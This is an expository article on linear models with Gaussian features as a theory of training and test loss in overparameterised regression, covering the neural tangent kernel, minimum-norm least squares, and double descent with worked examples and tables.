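# Linear models with Gaussian features as a theory of training and test loss in overparameterised regression

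## A neural network treated as linear in its parameters

Regression is the task of predicting a number (the label) from an input, using labelled training examples. A regression model is overparameterised if it has more adjustable parameters than training examples. Most neural networks are overparameterised, and nobody has a general formula for their error on new inputs. The linear model with Gaussian features is a simplified substitute. It also has more parameters than training examples, but its output is a linear function of those parameters, and the quantities that multiply them (the features) follow a Gaussian distribution. These simplifications give explicit formulas for its average squared-error loss on training data and on new data.

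Interest in this model comes from a puzzle about overfitting. Standard statistical advice is that a model with more parameters than examples will fit the noise in the labels and so predict badly. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. One of their networks had 1,649,402 parameters, about 33 per photograph. Without any explicit regularisation, it correctly classified every training image and 85.75% of the test images. They then trained the same network on the same images with random labels. It still fitted the training set perfectly, but its test accuracy fell to 9.78%, chance level. When they randomised only some of the labels, their networks still fitted the training set perfectly, and test error rose gradually with the share of random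 labels.

An explanation based only on the network's size applies equally to the true and the random labels, so it cannot account for the difference in test accuracy. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) makes the same point. If the networks were in effect a simple class of models, training error on the random labels would have been high, but it was not.

The puzzle also arises in linear models. Zhang and colleagues fitted a kernel model, which is linear in its parameters, exactly to the training labels of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Its test error was 1.2%, and a regularisation penalty did not reduce it. In *A Toy Model*, Grosse recommends asking whether any given neural network phenomenon also occurs in linear regression, because linear algebra can often settle the question.

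### Linearisation and the tangent kernel

Let f(x; θ) be the output of a network at input x, where θ is the list of its p parameters, and let θ₀ be their values before training. If training changes the parameters only a little, a first-order Taylor expansion describes the result:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + φ(x)ᵀ(θ − θ₀), with φ(x) = ∇_θ f(x; θ₀).

The vector φ(x) has one entry per parameter, and entry j is the rate at which the output at x changes with parameter j. Since the gradient is taken at θ₀, φ(x) stays the same throughout training and acts as a list of features of the input. Fitting the network then means choosing the weights θ − θ₀ that multiply those features, which is linear regression.

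For example, suppose a network with one hidden layer computes f(x; θ) as a sum over N hidden units of a_j g(u_jᵀx), where g is a nonlinear function and x has d entries. The feature for the output weight a_j is g(u_jᵀx), and the features for the input weights u_j are the d entries of a_j g′(u_jᵀx)x. The network therefore has N(d + 1) features, most of them nonlinear in x, so its linearised version can still represent a nonlinear function of the input while being linear in the parameters. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) also emphasises this distinction.

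The term f(x; θ₀) does not change during training, so one can subtract it from the labels. One can also initialise the network so that its output is zero. Montanari (2025), in *Overparametrized models*, does this by giving every hidden unit a copy with the same input weights and the opposite output sign.

The inner product K(x, x′) = φ(x)ᵀφ(x′) is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). It measures how strongly a small gradient step on the example x′ moves the output at x. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced it and proved that, as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, it tends to a fixed function and stays constant during training. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) showed that the trained parameters follow the linearised model in the same limit. Networks of practical size can differ considerably from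 the linearised model, depending on their width and scaling.

### Training loss, test loss and least squares

Suppose there are n training examples. The feature matrix Φ is the n-by-p matrix whose rows are their feature vectors. The labels form a vector

y = Φw + ε,

where w holds the true weights of the target and ε holds independent errors with mean 0 and variance σ², the label noise. For fitted weights ŵ, the training loss is the mean squared error on the examples used for fitting, ‖y − Φŵ‖²/n. The test loss is the expected squared error on a fresh noisy example. If the features have mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, it equals

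σ² + (ŵ − w)ᵀΣ(ŵ − w).

Even with perfect weights, the test loss is σ², because the noise in a fresh label can't be predicted. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) leaves this constant out of its definition of risk, while Grosse and Lee and colleagues put a factor of one half in front of the squared error.

When the model has fewer parameters than examples (p < n) and the columns of Φ are linearly independent, exactly one weight vector minimises the training loss. The interpolation threshold, p = n, is the smallest number of parameters at which the model can match any set of labels exactly. When p > n, infinitely many weight vectors achieve zero training loss. They form an affine subspace of dimension p − n, and their test losses can differ greatly.

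### The pseudoinverse and the cost of noise

The pseudoinverse Φ⁺ gives the least-squares weights of smallest norm for the labels y, ŵ = Φ⁺y. It can be computed from the singular value decomposition Φ = USVᵀ, where U and V have orthonormal columns and S is diagonal. The diagonal entries s of S are the singular values, the factors by which Φ stretches or shrinks particular directions in weight space. The pseudoinverse is VS⁺Uᵀ, where S⁺ replaces each nonzero s with 1/s and keeps the zeros. If Φ has full rank, this simplifies to (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀ when p < n and to Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹ when p > n.

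The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For Φ⁺, the square of this norm is the sum of 1/s² over the nonzero singular values, so a single small s can dominate it. Take two examples and two parameters, with

Φ = [1, 0.9; 0.9, 1],

where the semicolon separates the rows. The singular values are 1.9 and 0.1. The squared Frobenius norm of Φ itself is a modest 3.62, but for Φ⁺ it is 1/1.9² + 1/0.1² ≈ 0.28 + 100 = 100.28.

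Suppose the true weights are (1, 1), so the noiseless labels are (1.9, 1.9). Adding errors of 0.1 and −0.1 changes the labels to (2.0, 1.8), and the only weights that fit these exactly are (2, 0). Each weight has moved by 1, ten times the size of the errors, because the errors lie along the direction that Φ shrinks by a factor of ten. Two errors of +0.1 would have moved each weight by only about 0.05.

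Independent noise adds an expected squared error of σ²‖Φ⁺‖² to the weights, where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. The effect on test loss also depends on the distribution of new feature vectors. In the example, the fitted weights (2, 0) give the right prediction for a new feature vector (1, 1), but for (1, −1) they predict 2 when the true value is 0. The covariance-weighted norm accounts for this dependence, and noise adds σ²‖Σ^(1/2)Φ⁺‖² to the test loss. Hastie and colleagues derive the same quantity in the form (σ²/n)Tr(Σ̂⁺Σ), where Σ̂ = ΦᵀΦ/n is the covariance measured on the training set.

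The two forms of the norm can differ greatly. If the features of new examples have equal variance in every direction (Σ = I), noise adds 100.28σ² to the test loss in the example. If they vary just as the two training rows do (Σ = Σ̂), noise adds only σ², because new examples rarely point along the badly fitted direction. Noise therefore raises the test loss a lot when the training set happens to contain little variation in a direction in which new examples vary a lot. This mismatch is typical when p is close to n.

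### Why gradient descent reaches the minimum-norm solution

An overparameterised model has many exact fits, so its test loss depends on which one training arrives at. Gradient descent on the squared error repeats the step

ŵ ← ŵ + tΦᵀ(y − Φŵ),

with a small step size t. Multiplying any vector by Φᵀ yields a weighted sum of the rows of Φ. If ŵ starts at zero, it therefore remains a combination of the training examples' feature vectors at every step.

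Each step multiplies the distance to the solution along a direction with singular value s by 1 − ts². Along a direction with s = 0, the gradient vanishes and the weight stays at zero. If the rows of Φ are independent and t is at most 1 over the largest s², the steps converge to an exact fit. This fit has the form ŵ = Φᵀa for some vector a, so Φŵ = y becomes ΦΦᵀa = y. These n equations in n unknowns have a single solution, so the limit is ŵ = Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹y = Φ⁺y. Zhang and colleagues make this argument for stochastic gradient descent, whose steps use one example at a time and so also add only multiples of feature vectors.

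The weights ŵ have the smallest norm of any exact fit. As Rhee explains in *The Learning Mechanics Introduction to Neural Networks*, any other exact fit has the form ŵ + v with Φv = 0. Such a v is perpendicular to every row of Φ and hence to ŵ, so Pythagoras's theorem gives ‖ŵ + v‖² = ‖ŵ‖² + ‖v‖². For a single example with features (3, 4) and label 5, gradient descent from zero moves along the line through (3, 4) and stops at (0.6, 0.8), which has norm 1. The weights (0, 1.25) also fit the label but have norm 1.25.

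For a linearised network, zero weights mean θ = θ₀, so training leads to the exact fit closest to the initial parameters. The forum post *How To Think About Overparameterized Models* applies this picture to neural networks in general, describing training as a descent to the nearest point on a surface of perfect fits. One commenter objected that gradient descent can take strongly curved paths and does not store its starting point. The objection fails for the linear model because the steps never leave the span of the training features, but it applies to a network whose gradients change during training.

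The prediction at a new input x can also be written with the kernel alone, as k(x)ᵀ(ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹y, where k(x) lists the values of K between x and the n training inputs, and ΦΦᵀ contains the values of K between each pair of training inputs. The number of parameters can be infinite, since the calculation involves only an n-by-n matrix.

A small norm is an appealing notion of simplicity, and *Fit without fear* (2021) notes that minimum-norm solutions can predict well even where the norm does not measure the smoothness of a function. But the norm is a poor way to compare different sets of features. In the MNIST experiment, the minimum-norm solution on raw pixels had a norm of about 220. After a wavelet transform of the images, the norm rose to 390, yet the test error fell from 1.2% to 0.6%. Minimising the norm selects one fit for a given Φ, but how well that fit predicts depends on how well the features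 suit the target.

### The minimum-norm solution as a posterior mean

Probability theory offers a second route to the same weights. Suppose that, before seeing any labels, one believes the true weights to be independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance σ_w², and that the labels contain no noise, so y = Φw. Then w and y are jointly Gaussian. The covariance of w with y is σ_w²Φᵀ, and the covariance of y is σ_w²ΦΦᵀ. The standard formula for a conditional Gaussian mean gives

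E[w | y] = σ_w²Φᵀ(σ_w²ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹y = Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹y = Φ⁺y.

The variance σ_w² cancels, leaving the minimum-norm solution. The labels determine the part of w that lies in the span of the training features. They carry no information about the perpendicular part, so the best guess for it is still zero. With the single example above, the posterior mean is again (0.6, 0.8), and the uncertainty along the perpendicular direction (4, −3) is unchanged from the prior.

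A posterior mean minimises expected squared error, so under these assumptions no other method has a lower average test loss than minimum-norm interpolation. If the labels contain noise, the posterior mean becomes Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ + (σ²/σ_w²)I)⁻¹y, which no longer fits the labels exactly. A different prior also favours a different fit. *A Regularization-Sharpness Tradeoff for Linear Interpolators* (2026) considers priors whose density falls off as exp(−Σ|w_i|^q/c), where c is a constant. Setting q = 2 gives the Gaussian, and other values of q correspond to other ideas of what makes a weight vector simple.

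*How To Think About Overparameterized Models* treats a network's random initial parameters as the prior. This is correct in linear regression, where gradient descent from random Gaussian weights w₀ ends at Φ⁺y + (I − Φ⁺Φ)w₀, a random draw from the posterior. Lee and colleagues found that it is also correct for wide networks if only the last layer trains. When all layers train, the outputs at initialisation generally follow a different kernel from the NTK, and the trained networks are not draws from the posterior of any probabilistic model. The weight prior in the linear theory is an assumption about the target and does not describe how a network is initialised.

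### What the three assumptions buy

The theory assumes a model that is linear in its parameters, Gaussian features and a prior on the weights. Linearity turns training into least squares, which has the explicit solution Φ⁺y and no suboptimal local minima. But it also means the features cannot adapt to the data, and Simon and colleagues note that linearised networks therefore often overstate how many examples a real network needs. The forum note *On the surprising effectiveness of linear regression as a toy model* offers a guess at another reason linear regression may describe ordinary networks, which is that many weight updates affect only a small cluster of similar inputs, on which the target is nearly linear.

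Gaussian features make it possible to average over training sets. If each row of Φ is an independent Gaussian vector with covariance Σ, then Φ = ZΣ^(1/2), where the entries of Z are independent standard Gaussians. Random matrix theory then describes the singular values of Φ when it is large, and the inputs matter only through Σ. The assumption cannot be exactly true of a network with far more parameters than inputs, since all p features are functions of the same d numbers. Hastie and colleagues instead use a universality hypothesis, which says that the test loss of a large problem barely changes if Gaussian vectors with the same covariance replace the actual features. They proved one case of it, for features from a single random layer with a purely nonlinear activation function. How well the hypothesis holds for real data has to be tested empirically. *Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local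 Theory of Banach Spaces* (2026) also uses the Gaussian model, studying overparameterised regression on features of equal variance.

The weight prior lets us average the test loss over targets. Without noise, the minimum-norm solution misses the part of w perpendicular to the training features, so the test loss is wᵀΠΣΠw, with Π = I − Φ⁺Φ, which depends on the direction of w. If the true weights are independent with mean 0 and variance σ_w², the average test loss is σ_w²Tr(ΠΣ), which depends on the weights only through σ_w². The weights need not be Gaussian for this result.

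The weight prior can change the conclusions, though it may look like the most harmless of the three. Hastie and colleagues found that if the target's weights spread evenly over the directions of feature space, the test loss behaves much as it does with features of equal variance. If the weights concentrate on the directions of largest variance, the test loss can instead keep falling as the number of parameters grows without limit.

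### Covariance eigenvalues and the power law

The eigenvectors of Σ are perpendicular directions in feature space along which the features are uncorrelated, and the eigenvalue λ_i is the variance of the features along direction i. Under the weight prior, direction i contributes σ_w²λ_i on average to the variance of the labels. Directions with large eigenvalues therefore carry most of the signal, and gradient descent fits them fastest.

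In many natural datasets the eigenvalues fall roughly as a power of their rank. The power-law spectrum idealises this as λ_i = i^−(1+α), with α > 0 so that the total variance is finite even with infinitely many features. For α = 1, the eigenvalues are 1/i² and sum to π²/6 ≈ 1.645.

| Direction i | Eigenvalue λ_i | Share of total variance in directions 1 to i | Variance beyond direction i |
|---|---|---|---|
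| 1 | 1 | 60.8% | 0.645 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 76.0% | 0.395 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 89.0% | 0.181 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 94.2% | 0.095 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 99.4% | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 0.000001 | 99.9% | 0.001 |

The last column falls roughly as 1/i, so halving the remaining variance takes twice as many directions. For general α, the variance beyond direction i is about i^−α/α once i is large, so it is convenient to write the exponent as 1 + α. The tail is long when α is small, and at α = 0.1 halving the remaining variance takes about a thousand times as many directions. Montanari writes the eigenvalues as i^−α with α above 1, so his α corresponds to 1 + α here.

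The tail matters most when a model lacks some of the features on which the target depends. Uncorrelated Gaussian variables are independent, so the missing part of the target behaves exactly like extra label noise. The effective noise τ² is the label noise σ² plus the variance of the missing part. It equals σ² if the model has every relevant feature, and σ² + 0.095σ_w² if α = 1 and the model has only the first ten directions.

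| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | number of training examples |
| p | number of parameters, and so of features |
| α | decay of the power-law spectrum, λ_i = i^−(1+α) |
| σ² | variance of the label noise |
| σ_w² | variance of each true weight under the weight prior |
| τ² | effective noise: σ² plus the variance of the part of the target that the features cannot express |

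## Gaussian features of equal variance: exact training and test loss

In the simplest version of the theory, every feature has the same variance, so Σ is the identity matrix. The average training and test loss then have short formulas that are exact for any number of examples and parameters. Breiman and Freedman (1983), in *How Many Variables Should Be Entered in a Regression Equation?*, studied the case with no more parameters than examples. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2020), in *Two Models of Double Descent for Weak Features*, extended the test loss formula to any number of parameters.

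### The theorem

Suppose there are D features, each an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The label is their sum, weighted by the true weights β = (β₁, …, β_D), plus label noise of variance σ². A model uses only a set T of p features, whose true weights are β_T. T must not depend on the training data. The model fits its p weights by minimum-norm least squares, ŵ = Φ⁺y, where Φ holds only the features in T.

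As before, the omitted features act as extra label noise. Their contribution has a variance equal to the sum of the squared omitted weights, so the effective noise is

τ² = σ² + ‖β‖² − ‖β_T‖².

The theorem gives the losses averaged over training sets:

| Number of parameters | Expected training loss | Expected test loss |
|---|---|---|
| p ≤ n − 2 | τ²(1 − p/n) | τ²(1 + p/(n − p − 1)) |
| p from n − 1 to n + 1 | τ²/n at p = n − 1, then 0 | infinite |
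| p ≥ n + 2 | 0 | ‖β_T‖²(1 − n/p) + τ²(1 + n/(p − n − 1)) |

Omitted features act as pure noise only if they are independent of the included ones. If the two groups are correlated, the included features partly predict what the omitted ones contribute. Hastie and colleagues show that with Gaussian features, this predictable part changes the weights the model should learn, and only the rest counts as noise.

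### Fewer parameters than examples

Write the training labels as y = Φβ_T + η, where η collects the label noise and the omitted features. Its n entries are independent of Φ and of each other, with variance τ². When p < n, Φ⁺Φ is the identity matrix, so

ŵ = Φ⁺(Φβ_T + η) = β_T + Φ⁺η.

The weights are right on average, and all of their error comes from η.

The training loss depends on the residual y − Φŵ = (I − ΦΦ⁺)η. The matrix ΦΦ⁺ projects onto the p-dimensional space spanned by the columns of Φ. The fit absorbs the part of η in that space, so the residual is the part in the other n − p dimensions. The noise has mean square τ² in each dimension, so the squared residuals sum to (n − p)τ² on average. Dividing by n gives an expected training loss of τ²(1 − p/n). This holds for any distribution of features, as long as η is independent of them and Φ has full rank.

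For the test loss, recall that fitting noise of variance τ² adds τ²‖Σ^(1/2)Φ⁺‖², which is τ²‖Φ⁺‖² when Σ = I. The fresh example's own noise adds another τ², so the expected test loss is

τ²(1 + E‖Φ⁺‖²),

and only the average squared Frobenius norm of the pseudoinverse remains to be found.

When p < n, this squared norm is the trace of (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹, the sum of its p diagonal entries. Because the columns of Φ are Gaussian, their matrix of inner products ΦᵀΦ has a Wishart distribution, and its inverse has an inverse-Wishart distribution. A geometric argument gives the mean of the inverse. Diagonal entry j of (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ equals 1/r_j², where r_j is the distance from column j to the span of the other p − 1 columns. Column j is a Gaussian vector in n dimensions and is independent of the others, so its component perpendicular to their span has k = n − (p − 1) independent standard Gaussian coordinates. The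 squared length r_j² is the sum of their squares, so it has a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom.

The chi-squared density is proportional to x^(k/2−1)e^(−x/2). Multiplying it by 1/x and integrating gives

E[1/r_j²] = Γ(k/2 − 1)/(2Γ(k/2)) = 1/(k − 2) for k ≥ 3,

where Γ is the gamma function. For k = 1 or 2, the integral diverges at x = 0. Each diagonal entry thus averages 1/(n − p − 1), and adding up the p entries gives

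E‖Φ⁺‖² = p/(n − p − 1) for p ≤ n − 2.

Substituting this into τ²(1 + E‖Φ⁺‖²) completes the formula for the underparameterised side.

### More parameters than examples

When p > n, the model fits the training labels exactly and the training loss is zero. The matrix P = Φ⁺Φ is no longer the identity but projects onto the span of the n rows of Φ. The error in the weights is now

β_T − ŵ = (I − P)β_T − Φ⁺η.

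The first term is the lost signal, the part of the true weights outside the row span. The second lies inside the row span and comes from fitting noise. The two are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add, and the expected test loss is

τ² + E‖(I − P)β_T‖² + τ²E‖Φ⁺‖².

The average lost signal follows from rotational symmetry. Rotating every feature vector leaves the distribution of a standard Gaussian matrix unchanged, so the row span is a random n-dimensional subspace with no preferred direction. Projecting the fixed vector β_T onto this subspace therefore gives the same average squared length as projecting a random vector of the same length onto a fixed subspace, a swap Meilă (2021) uses in *Lecture Notes VII* to simplify the calculation. If the fixed subspace is the first n coordinates, the projection keeps n of the random vector's p coordinates. The squares of all p coordinates have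 equal averages and sum to ‖β_T‖², so the model captures a share n/p of the total on average and loses ‖β_T‖²(1 − n/p).

For the noise, ‖Φ⁺‖² is now the trace of (ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹, and the earlier argument applies to rows instead of columns. Each of the n rows is a Gaussian vector in p dimensions. Its squared distance from the span of the other n − 1 rows follows a chi-squared distribution with p − n + 1 degrees of freedom. The reciprocal averages 1/(p − n − 1), so

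E‖Φ⁺‖² = n/(p − n − 1) for p ≥ n + 2.

Both results for the norm can be written as min(n, p)/(|n − p| − 1), because transposing a standard Gaussian matrix swaps n and p without changing its singular values.

The row distances also explain why extra parameters let the model fit noise with smaller changes to its weights. Let r_i be the distance from row i to the span of the other rows. The smallest weight change that raises the prediction on example i by 1 and leaves the other training predictions unchanged has length 1/r_i. When p is barely above n, each row lies almost entirely in the span of the others, so r_i is small and fitting a modest error in one label changes the weights a lot. When p is much larger than n, each row has a long component orthogonal to the span of the others, so fitting the same error barely changes the weights.

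The argument relies on rotational symmetry and on the independence of the entries of Φ. *Shaping double descent in quantum extreme learning through model design* (2026) notes that, by a theorem of Maxwell, only Gaussian features have both properties. The paper uses Gaussian features to make the explanation clearer, and says that they often have little practical use in modern machine learning.

### An infinite average from finite losses

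At p = n the chi-squared distribution has one degree of freedom, and at p = n − 1 and p = n + 1 it has two. In all three cases its reciprocal has an infinite mean, so the expected test loss is infinite. The test loss for a given training set is still finite with probability one.

In the smallest case at the threshold, with one example and one parameter, Φ is a single standard Gaussian number z. Averaged over the noise, the noise adds τ²/z² to the test loss. In half of all training sets z² exceeds 0.455, so the added loss is below 2.2τ². But in about 0.8% of training sets |z| is below 0.01, and the added loss is more than 10,000τ². Smaller values of |z| are rarer, but 1/z² grows so fast that the average over training sets diverges. In a simulation at the threshold, the running average of the test loss therefore never settles down, because one training set can outweigh all the previous ones.

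The average describes individual training sets better away from the threshold. Belkin and colleagues prove that the squared error of the weights concentrates around a predictable value as n grows with p/n fixed at a value other than 1. But their probability bounds are only useful for large samples, and are too weak to guarantee anything for 40 examples and up to 100 parameters.

### Unequal variances below the threshold

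On the underparameterised side, the cost of noise is the same for every invertible feature covariance. To see this, write Φ = ZΣ^(1/2), with Z standard Gaussian as before. For p < n, the squared covariance-weighted norm is

‖Σ^(1/2)Φ⁺‖² = Tr(Σ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹) = Tr(Σ · Σ^(−1/2)(ZᵀZ)⁻¹Σ^(−1/2)) = Tr((ZᵀZ)⁻¹).

The covariance cancels, so the average is p/(n − p − 1), as with equal variances. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, obtain the same result from the inverse-Wishart mean, E[(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹] = Σ⁻¹/(n − p − 1). This formula also shows that the weights are poorly determined in directions of small variance, but new examples vary little in those directions, and the two effects cancel exactly.

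This can also be explained without matrices. Rescaling or mixing the features does not change the set of functions the model can express. Below the threshold, exactly one of these functions minimises the training loss, so the fitted predictions stay the same. Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, makes this point for any feature distribution.

Above the threshold the argument fails, because many functions fit the data and the choice between them depends on the norm of the weights. In the earlier example, the features were (3, 4), the label was 5 and the minimum-norm weights were (0.6, 0.8). Doubling the scale of the second feature changes the features to (3, 8) and the minimum-norm weights to about (0.21, 0.55). In the original units these weights are (0.21, 1.10), which is a different function that relies more on the second feature. Above the threshold, both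 the weighted norm and the lost signal therefore depend on the eigenvalues of Σ.

### How favourable Gaussian features are

Mourtada also showed that, below the threshold, noise of variance σ² adds at least σ²p/(n − p + 1) to the expected test loss of least squares, whatever the feature distribution. For Gaussian features it adds σ²p/(n − p − 1). With n = 40 and p = 20, the lower bound is 0.95σ² and the Gaussian value is 1.05σ², so no other feature distribution could do much better. At p = 38 the gap is wider, with a lower bound of 12.7σ² and a Gaussian value of 38σ².

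The proof uses leverage, which is the rate at which the fitted value at an example changes with that example's own label. Let ℓ be the leverage of a new example after adding it to the n training examples and refitting. Noise in the training labels then adds σ² times the average of ℓ/(1 − ℓ) to the test loss. The average of ℓ is p/(n + 1) for any distribution that gives Φ full rank, but ℓ/(1 − ℓ) is convex, so uneven leverage raises its average. In high dimensions, Gaussian feature vectors all have nearly the same length and point in random directions, which keeps leverage even. Test loss should be higher for data with a few extreme examples.

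Rosset and Tibshirani compared the formula with simulations that used 100 examples and 50 features, with correlations of 0.9 between features in the same block, and averaged the results over 5,000 repetitions. The formula was extremely accurate for Gaussian features despite the strong correlations, and very accurate for uniformly distributed features. For features with a heavy-tailed distribution (Student's t with four degrees of freedom), the test loss due to noise was well above the formula's value.

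### The ratio of test loss to training loss

Below the threshold, τ² multiplies both losses, so it cancels from their ratio:

test loss / training loss = n(n − 1)/((n − p)(n − p − 1)) ≈ 1/(1 − p/n)².

A model with half as many parameters as examples therefore has a test loss about four times its training loss, however noisy the data. The approximation is poor close to the threshold. For n = 40 and p = 38, it gives 400, while the exact ratio is 780.

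The gap between training and test loss has two sources, which Rosset and Tibshirani separate by considering new labels at the training feature vectors. The model fits some of the noise in the training labels, which lowers the training loss to τ²(1 − p/n). With fresh label noise at the same feature vectors, the loss is τ²(1 + p/n). Drawing new feature vectors as well raises it to the test loss.

| Loss in units of τ², for n = 40 | p = 20 | p = 38 |
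|---|---|---|
| Training labels | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| New labels at the training inputs | 1.50 | 1.95 |
| New labels at new inputs | 2.05 | 39.00 |

The loss at the old inputs never exceeds 2τ², so almost all of the peak in test loss comes from the mismatch between training inputs and new ones.

Because the ratio depends only on n and p, multiplying the observed training loss by it gives an estimate of the test loss. Rosset and Tibshirani identify this as the S_p criterion, which Tukey and others studied in the 1960s, and the approximate form as generalised cross-validation. Breiman and Freedman showed that S_p is an asymptotically optimal rule for choosing how many variables to include. With half as many parameters as examples, the estimate has roughly 16 times the variance of one that uses the true noise variance, because the noise level has to be estimated from the residuals. Above the threshold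 the method is useless, since the training loss is zero whatever the test loss.

### A worked example with randomly chosen features

Belkin and colleagues illustrate the theorem with D = 100 features, n = 40 training examples, total signal ‖β‖² = 1 and label noise σ² = 0.04. The model picks its p features at random, so on average it includes a share p/D of the signal:

‖β_T‖² = p/100 and τ² = 1.04 − p/100.

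With p = 20, the effective noise is 0.84, of which 0.80 comes from omitted features. The training loss is 0.84 × (1 − 20/40) = 0.42, and the test loss is 0.84 × (1 + 20/19) = 1.72. With p = 60, the effective noise falls to 0.44. The lost signal contributes 0.6 × (1 − 40/60) = 0.20 to the test loss and the noise contributes 0.44 × (1 + 40/19) = 1.37, for a total of 1.57.

| Parameters p | Effective noise τ² | Average ‖Φ⁺‖² | Training loss | Test loss |
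|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 0 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.71 | 1.26 |
| 20 | 0.84 | 1.05 | 0.42 | 1.72 |
| 30 | 0.74 | 3.33 | 0.19 | 3.21 |
| 38 | 0.66 | 38 | 0.03 | 25.7 |
| 42 | 0.62 | 40 | 0 | 25.4 |
| 50 | 0.54 | 4.44 | 0 | 3.04 |
| 60 | 0.44 | 2.11 | 0 | 1.57 |
| 80 | 0.24 | 1.03 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0 | 0.67 |

A model with no features always predicts zero and has a test loss of 1.04. Adding features raises the test loss up to the threshold, even though the effective noise and the training loss both fall. Beyond the threshold the test loss falls, dropping below 1.04 at p = 73 and reaching its lowest value when the model uses all 100 features.

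The omitted features cause most of the peak. At p = 38, they account for 24.2 of the test loss, and label noise accounts for the other 0.04 × 39 = 1.56. A peak would therefore appear even without label noise. Belkin and colleagues demonstrate this in a second model, which has no label noise and fits a function on a circle with a random selection of waves. The omitted waves disturb the fit, and the test loss again diverges near p = n. *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models* (2026) studies this second model.

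For randomly chosen features, a rearrangement of the formula shows what drives the second descent. When p ≥ n + 2, the average test loss equals

σ² + ‖β‖²(1 − n/D) + τ² · n/(p − n − 1).

The first two terms do not depend on p. In the example, they add up to 0.04 + 0.60 = 0.64. Forty examples reveal 40 of the 100 directions in which the true weights can point, however large p is. A larger p brings in more signal but also spreads the search over more dimensions, and the two effects cancel. The test loss falls from 25.4 to 0.67 entirely because of the last term, the loss from fitting noise. This term falls because both the effective noise and the pseudoinverse shrink.

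Using all the features (p = D) gives a lower test loss than using none (p = 0) only if ‖β‖²/σ² exceeds D/(D − n − 1). In the example, the threshold is 1.69 and the ratio is 25. If the label noise were above 0.59, predicting zero would beat every model in the table.

### Choosing the most useful features first

The results change if the model includes the features in order of importance. Belkin and colleagues call this "prescient" selection and illustrate it with the same D, n, total signal and noise, but with squared weights β_j² proportional to 1/j². The most useful feature then carries 61% of the signal. The average test loss under random selection depends on the weights only through ‖β‖², so the table above also holds for this target, and any difference under prescient selection comes only from the order of the features.

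In this order, the theorem gives a test loss of 0.124 at p = 10 and a minimum of 0.119 at p = 14. The loss then climbs to a peak of 1.94 at p = 38. This peak is much lower than before because the omitted features now contain little signal. Past the threshold, the loss falls to 0.44 at p = 53, then rises to 0.67 at p = 100, where both orders use the same features. It rises again because the last features add almost no signal but still spread the fit over more dimensions.

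A simple rule explains the difference below the threshold. The test loss there is τ²(n − 1)/(n − p − 1). Adding feature j reduces τ² by β_j² and the denominator by one, so it lowers the test loss exactly when

β_j² > τ²/(n − p − 1).

For the first feature, the right-hand side is 1.04/39 = 0.027. A randomly chosen feature has an average squared weight of 0.01, which is too small for adding it to reduce the test loss. The most useful feature has a squared weight of 0.61, well above the threshold. The fourteenth feature is just above its threshold, and the fifteenth is just below. Adding a useful feature can therefore improve an underparameterised model, but the squared weight required rises steeply as p approaches n.

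Breiman and Freedman concluded that the best number of variables is a small fraction of the number of data points. This is sound advice for someone who knows which variables matter. Belkin and colleagues associate that situation with science and medicine, where researchers choose features using their knowledge of the phenomenon. They contrast it with image and speech recognition, where features are plentiful but individually weak. There, it may be best to use all of them. This keeps the model away from the peak without a tuned penalty, although such a penalty would also remove the peak.

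In this example, a modeller who knows which features matter can reach a test loss of 0.119 with 14 features, while one who doesn't can do no better than 0.67, with 100 features. Overparameterisation is the best option for the uninformed modeller, but it does not make up for the missing knowledge. These losses are averages, and individual results can differ from them. When a few features carry most of the signal, a small random selection does well or badly depending on whether it includes them.

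### Limits for large numbers of examples and parameters

Hastie and colleagues let n and p grow together, with p/n approaching a constant γ. Per unit of noise variance, the test loss added by noise tends to γ/(1 − γ) below the threshold and 1/(γ − 1) above it. The share of the signal lost above the threshold tends to 1 − 1/γ. The noise limits are the exact theorem's formulas without the −1 in their denominators, so they equal the exact values multiplied by (|n − p| − 1)/|n − p|. With 40 examples, the difference is small at p = 20, where the limit is 1 and the exact value is 1.05. At p = 38, the limit is 19, half the exact value.

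The limits are not exact, but they hold much more widely. The features need not be Gaussian, as long as their entries are independent with mean 0, variance 1 and slightly more than four finite moments, or slightly more than eight if the model omits some features. The limits also apply to the loss from almost any single large training set, not only to the average over many.

Hastie and colleagues also examine a case in which the model always has every relevant feature and the total signal is the same at every p. With a signal-to-noise ratio of 25, the overparameterised test loss is lowest at γ = 1.25 and rises beyond it, because extra parameters spread the same signal over more features without adding to it. The second descent can continue up to the largest model only if the added features contribute new information.

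To study cases between random and perfectly informed selection, they suppose that a model with p features misses a share (1 + p/n)^(−a) of the signal. A larger a means that the early features are more useful. If the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is above 1, the lowest test loss must lie beyond the threshold when a ≤ 1 + 1/SNR. At an SNR of 25 this means a ≤ 1.04, so a model with as many features as examples captures at most about half of the signal. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Under this assumption too, the test loss eventually rises again because later features contribute less and less.

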